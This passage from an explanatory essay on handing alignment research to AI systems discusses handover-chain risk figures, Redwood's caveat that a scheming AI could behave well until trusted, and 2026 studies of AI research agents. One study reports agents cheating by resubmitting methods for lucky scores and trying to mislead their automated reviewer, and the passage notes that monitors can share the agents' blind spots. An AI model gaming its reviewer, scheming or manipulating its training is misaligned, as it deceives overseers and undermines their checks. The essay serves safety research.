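| Work in a comparable field | Keep a field such as string theory out of the training data and see how much of it the AI can work out | The skills may not carry over to alignment |
| Trial work | Give the AI small safety projects before large ones | People can check only some of the results |
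| Exams | Compare its answers with expert judgements on hard conceptual problems | It may learn to copy the experts' mistakes |
| Unpublished research | See whether it can reproduce or improve on findings it has never read | There are few suitable projects |
| Opportunities to cheat | Leave an easy way to get a high score dishonestly | The AI may recognise the test |

Developers would also need to know how behaviour changes when supervision gets worse. They could train several versions of a system, giving the human supervisors an hour, a day or a week to check each task, and compare the versions on month-long projects. If all the versions did equally well, the quality of supervision might not matter much, and the system might behave well on tasks that nobody can supervise. If performance fell quickly as supervision got worse, developers would have a reason not to defer to the system. Either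 way, they would have to extrapolate, because people might need months or years to check a large conceptual project.

Redwood assumes that people have ruled out scheming by some other method before they rely on these tests, because a scheming system could pass most of them by behaving well until people handed over power. Redwood's estimate of more than 90% therefore applies only after people have ruled out scheming, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

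### The handover chain

Bowkis and colleagues describe automated alignment as a sequence. Agent N and human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. If pₖ is the chance that handover k succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that n handovers all succeed is

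P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of ten handovers succeeds with probability 0.95, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. At 0.99, the figure is about 90%. But the probability may change from one generation to the next.

| Chance that a handover fails | First 10 all succeed | First 50 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 8% |
| 1% every time | 90% | 61% |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 90% | 90% |
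| 5% at first, then a fifth more each time | 24% | 0% |

The third row is a numerical version of Redwood's basin. Each generation is half as likely to fail as the last, so the risks add up to a finite total and even an endless chain has about a 90% chance of success. In the fourth row, alignment gets harder faster than the systems get better at it, and the 18th handover is certain to fail. Nobody has data showing which row is closest to reality. Redwood thinks the extra work needed to stay in the basin could be negligible or ten times the work of making the systems more capable.

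The chance of success also depends on whether the generations share errors. Suppose there is a 4% chance that every generation relies on the same wrong theory, in which case the first handover fails. Otherwise, each handover has a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. The first handover still fails about 5% of the time, but all ten succeed 87% of the time, compared with 60% if each had an independent 5% risk. If all the risk came from the shared theory, all ten would succeed 95% of the time. Given the same initial risk, a chain is safer when most of that risk comes from one shared mistake than when each handover adds new risks.

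However, shared errors also make it harder to catch mistakes within a generation. Suppose a new system has a serious flaw in 20% of handovers and two AI reviewers each miss half of these flaws. If they miss flaws independently, both miss a quarter of them, so 5% of handovers fail. If they have identical blind spots, both miss half, so 10% of handovers fail and a chain of ten succeeds only 35% of the time. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, since they have the same weights and training. One idea in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (Clymer, 2025) is to use a varied population of AI systems that fail in different ways, so they can notice and repair each other's failures.

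A shared error might also stay hidden for several generations. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to manipulate its own training. Any research that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable all at once, even if earlier handovers had gone well.

These figures assume that every failure is final. If developers notice half of the failures in time and try again, a 95% chance of success per attempt becomes about 97.4% per handover, and all ten succeed 77% of the time. Control can help with alignment in this way because a failed handover may be reversible while control still works. After full deference, people depend on the AI systems to detect their own mistakes.

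### Stopping before superintelligence

One way to reduce the risk is to shorten the chain. Redwood would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for the job, and probably no more intelligent than the best human experts. Such systems are less likely to scheme and easier to supervise.

Greenblatt has described how developers might come to defer to AI systems on everything. They would first use control on systems that speed up research, then on systems as capable as the best experts, and they would rule out severe misalignment in the expert-level systems before deferring to them. These systems could replace every human working on AI safety without being superintelligent. Greenblatt would want them to have more than three years before anyone needed to build something much smarter. The systems could use this time to work out how to align a superintelligence, or they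 might recommend a longer delay or a different kind of AI.

Humans would then have to get only one handover right. With the earlier figures, this gives a 95% chance of success instead of 60%, but only as long as no one builds more capable systems. If a rival developer is about to build a superintelligence, the trusted systems may have to slow that developer down or build more capable successors of their own, perhaps before they are confident that they can align them. The remaining handovers would then still take place, but under time pressure.

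It may also be hard to stop at this level. The best human experts can learn a new subject from very little information. An AI that could do the same might quickly far surpass them by studying much more material than a person could read in a lifetime. Redwood guesses that AI systems can replace safety researchers without learning this efficiently, but it is not confident.

Nobody yet knows how to make even an expert-level system this trustworthy. Greenblatt acknowledges that he has no amazing proposals and that the main plan is to have controlled AI systems do a huge amount of research. One critic replied that this research would need new ideas, so the plan still depends on whether AI can do original alignment research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 provide some evidence on whether it can.

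### Research with a measurable target

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents problems that existing tests can measure. The study, partly from Anthropic, used agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model and covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. They could build on each other's results but were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

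Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the training had closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. For example, scores of 40%, 40% and 5% have an ordinary average of 28% but a geometric mean of 20%. A zero on any benchmark would make the geometric mean zero.

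The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

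The experiment that most resembled a handover used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one brought the model's score on simulated safety audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is encouraging for one handover across a small gap in ability, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same audit score that the researchers reported, which may exaggerate its success.

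Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the final reported methods came from a cheating attempt. But the monitor relied on Opus 4.8 to confirm suspected cheating, so it might have missed tricks that exploit a blind spot it shared with the agents.

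The study shows that agents can do useful alignment research when people have already identified a failure and found a way to measure it. They would have no defined target if a new kind of failure appeared only in more capable systems. Chen and colleagues also worry that the most serious failures may appear only over days of work, so testing each remedy would take much longer than 30 minutes and capability research could outpace alignment research.

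### Research with no measurable target

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike its training examples. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers.

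For each question, Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It reviewed the literature, fixed its own software problems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The agents did all the engineering except for one repair to the surrounding software, which the researchers had to make. This was better than expected, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

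The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

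Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. Even so, the results differ greatly from the other study's, though both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8. The agents did well when they could try many methods and keep the highest-scoring one, but badly when they had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

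The agents' own automated reviewer did not accept either paper in any of fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing their approach. If AI systems judge research better than they produce it, developers might use those judgements to train systems that do better research. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how accurate the reviewer was, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts.

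### An honest researcher can still be wrong

Carlsmith hopes AI labour will speed up alignment research, an important part of which is learning to predict how training on tasks that people can check affects behaviour on tasks they can't. If AI systems advanced this science quickly, people could have better grounds for trusting their successors. The results on measurable failures give this hope some support, because much of the research consists of experiments that agents can already run.

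The main objection is that honest research may still reach the wrong conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Yet one agent designed six signals to detect unfamiliar data and, when they failed, concluded that looking inside the model offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". He could see the mistake because he had spent months on the same question. Nobody will have comparable experience of aligning a superintelligence when an AI system first proposes a way to do it.

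Science has usually corrected such mistakes through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Most of these physicists were honest and competent, yet they changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They had decades to correct their mistake, but people who wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe may not get another chance.

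AI agents that do alignment research could also pass on their mistakes. People now choose most of the measures of alignment that agents try to improve, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing their own, which may contain flaws that humans find hard to spot. Every later study that relied on a flawed measure would inherit its error, and so might every later generation of AI.

They see two main ways to train AI systems for work that people can't judge reliably. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. For example, developers could train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then ask it to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, good predictions won't show that the system understands it. The other way is to split a hard judgement into parts that people can check, as debate does. This works best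 when a conclusion follows step by step from its parts. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may share the same mistakes, and no current method does this satisfactorily.

Researchers can study part of this problem before they have to rely on the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether non-experts working with AI reach the right conclusions on questions that only experts can judge. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI's help. Good results would justify partial deference to the AI systems on similar work. Full deference would also require evidence that their judgement holds up on questions that no human expert can answer.
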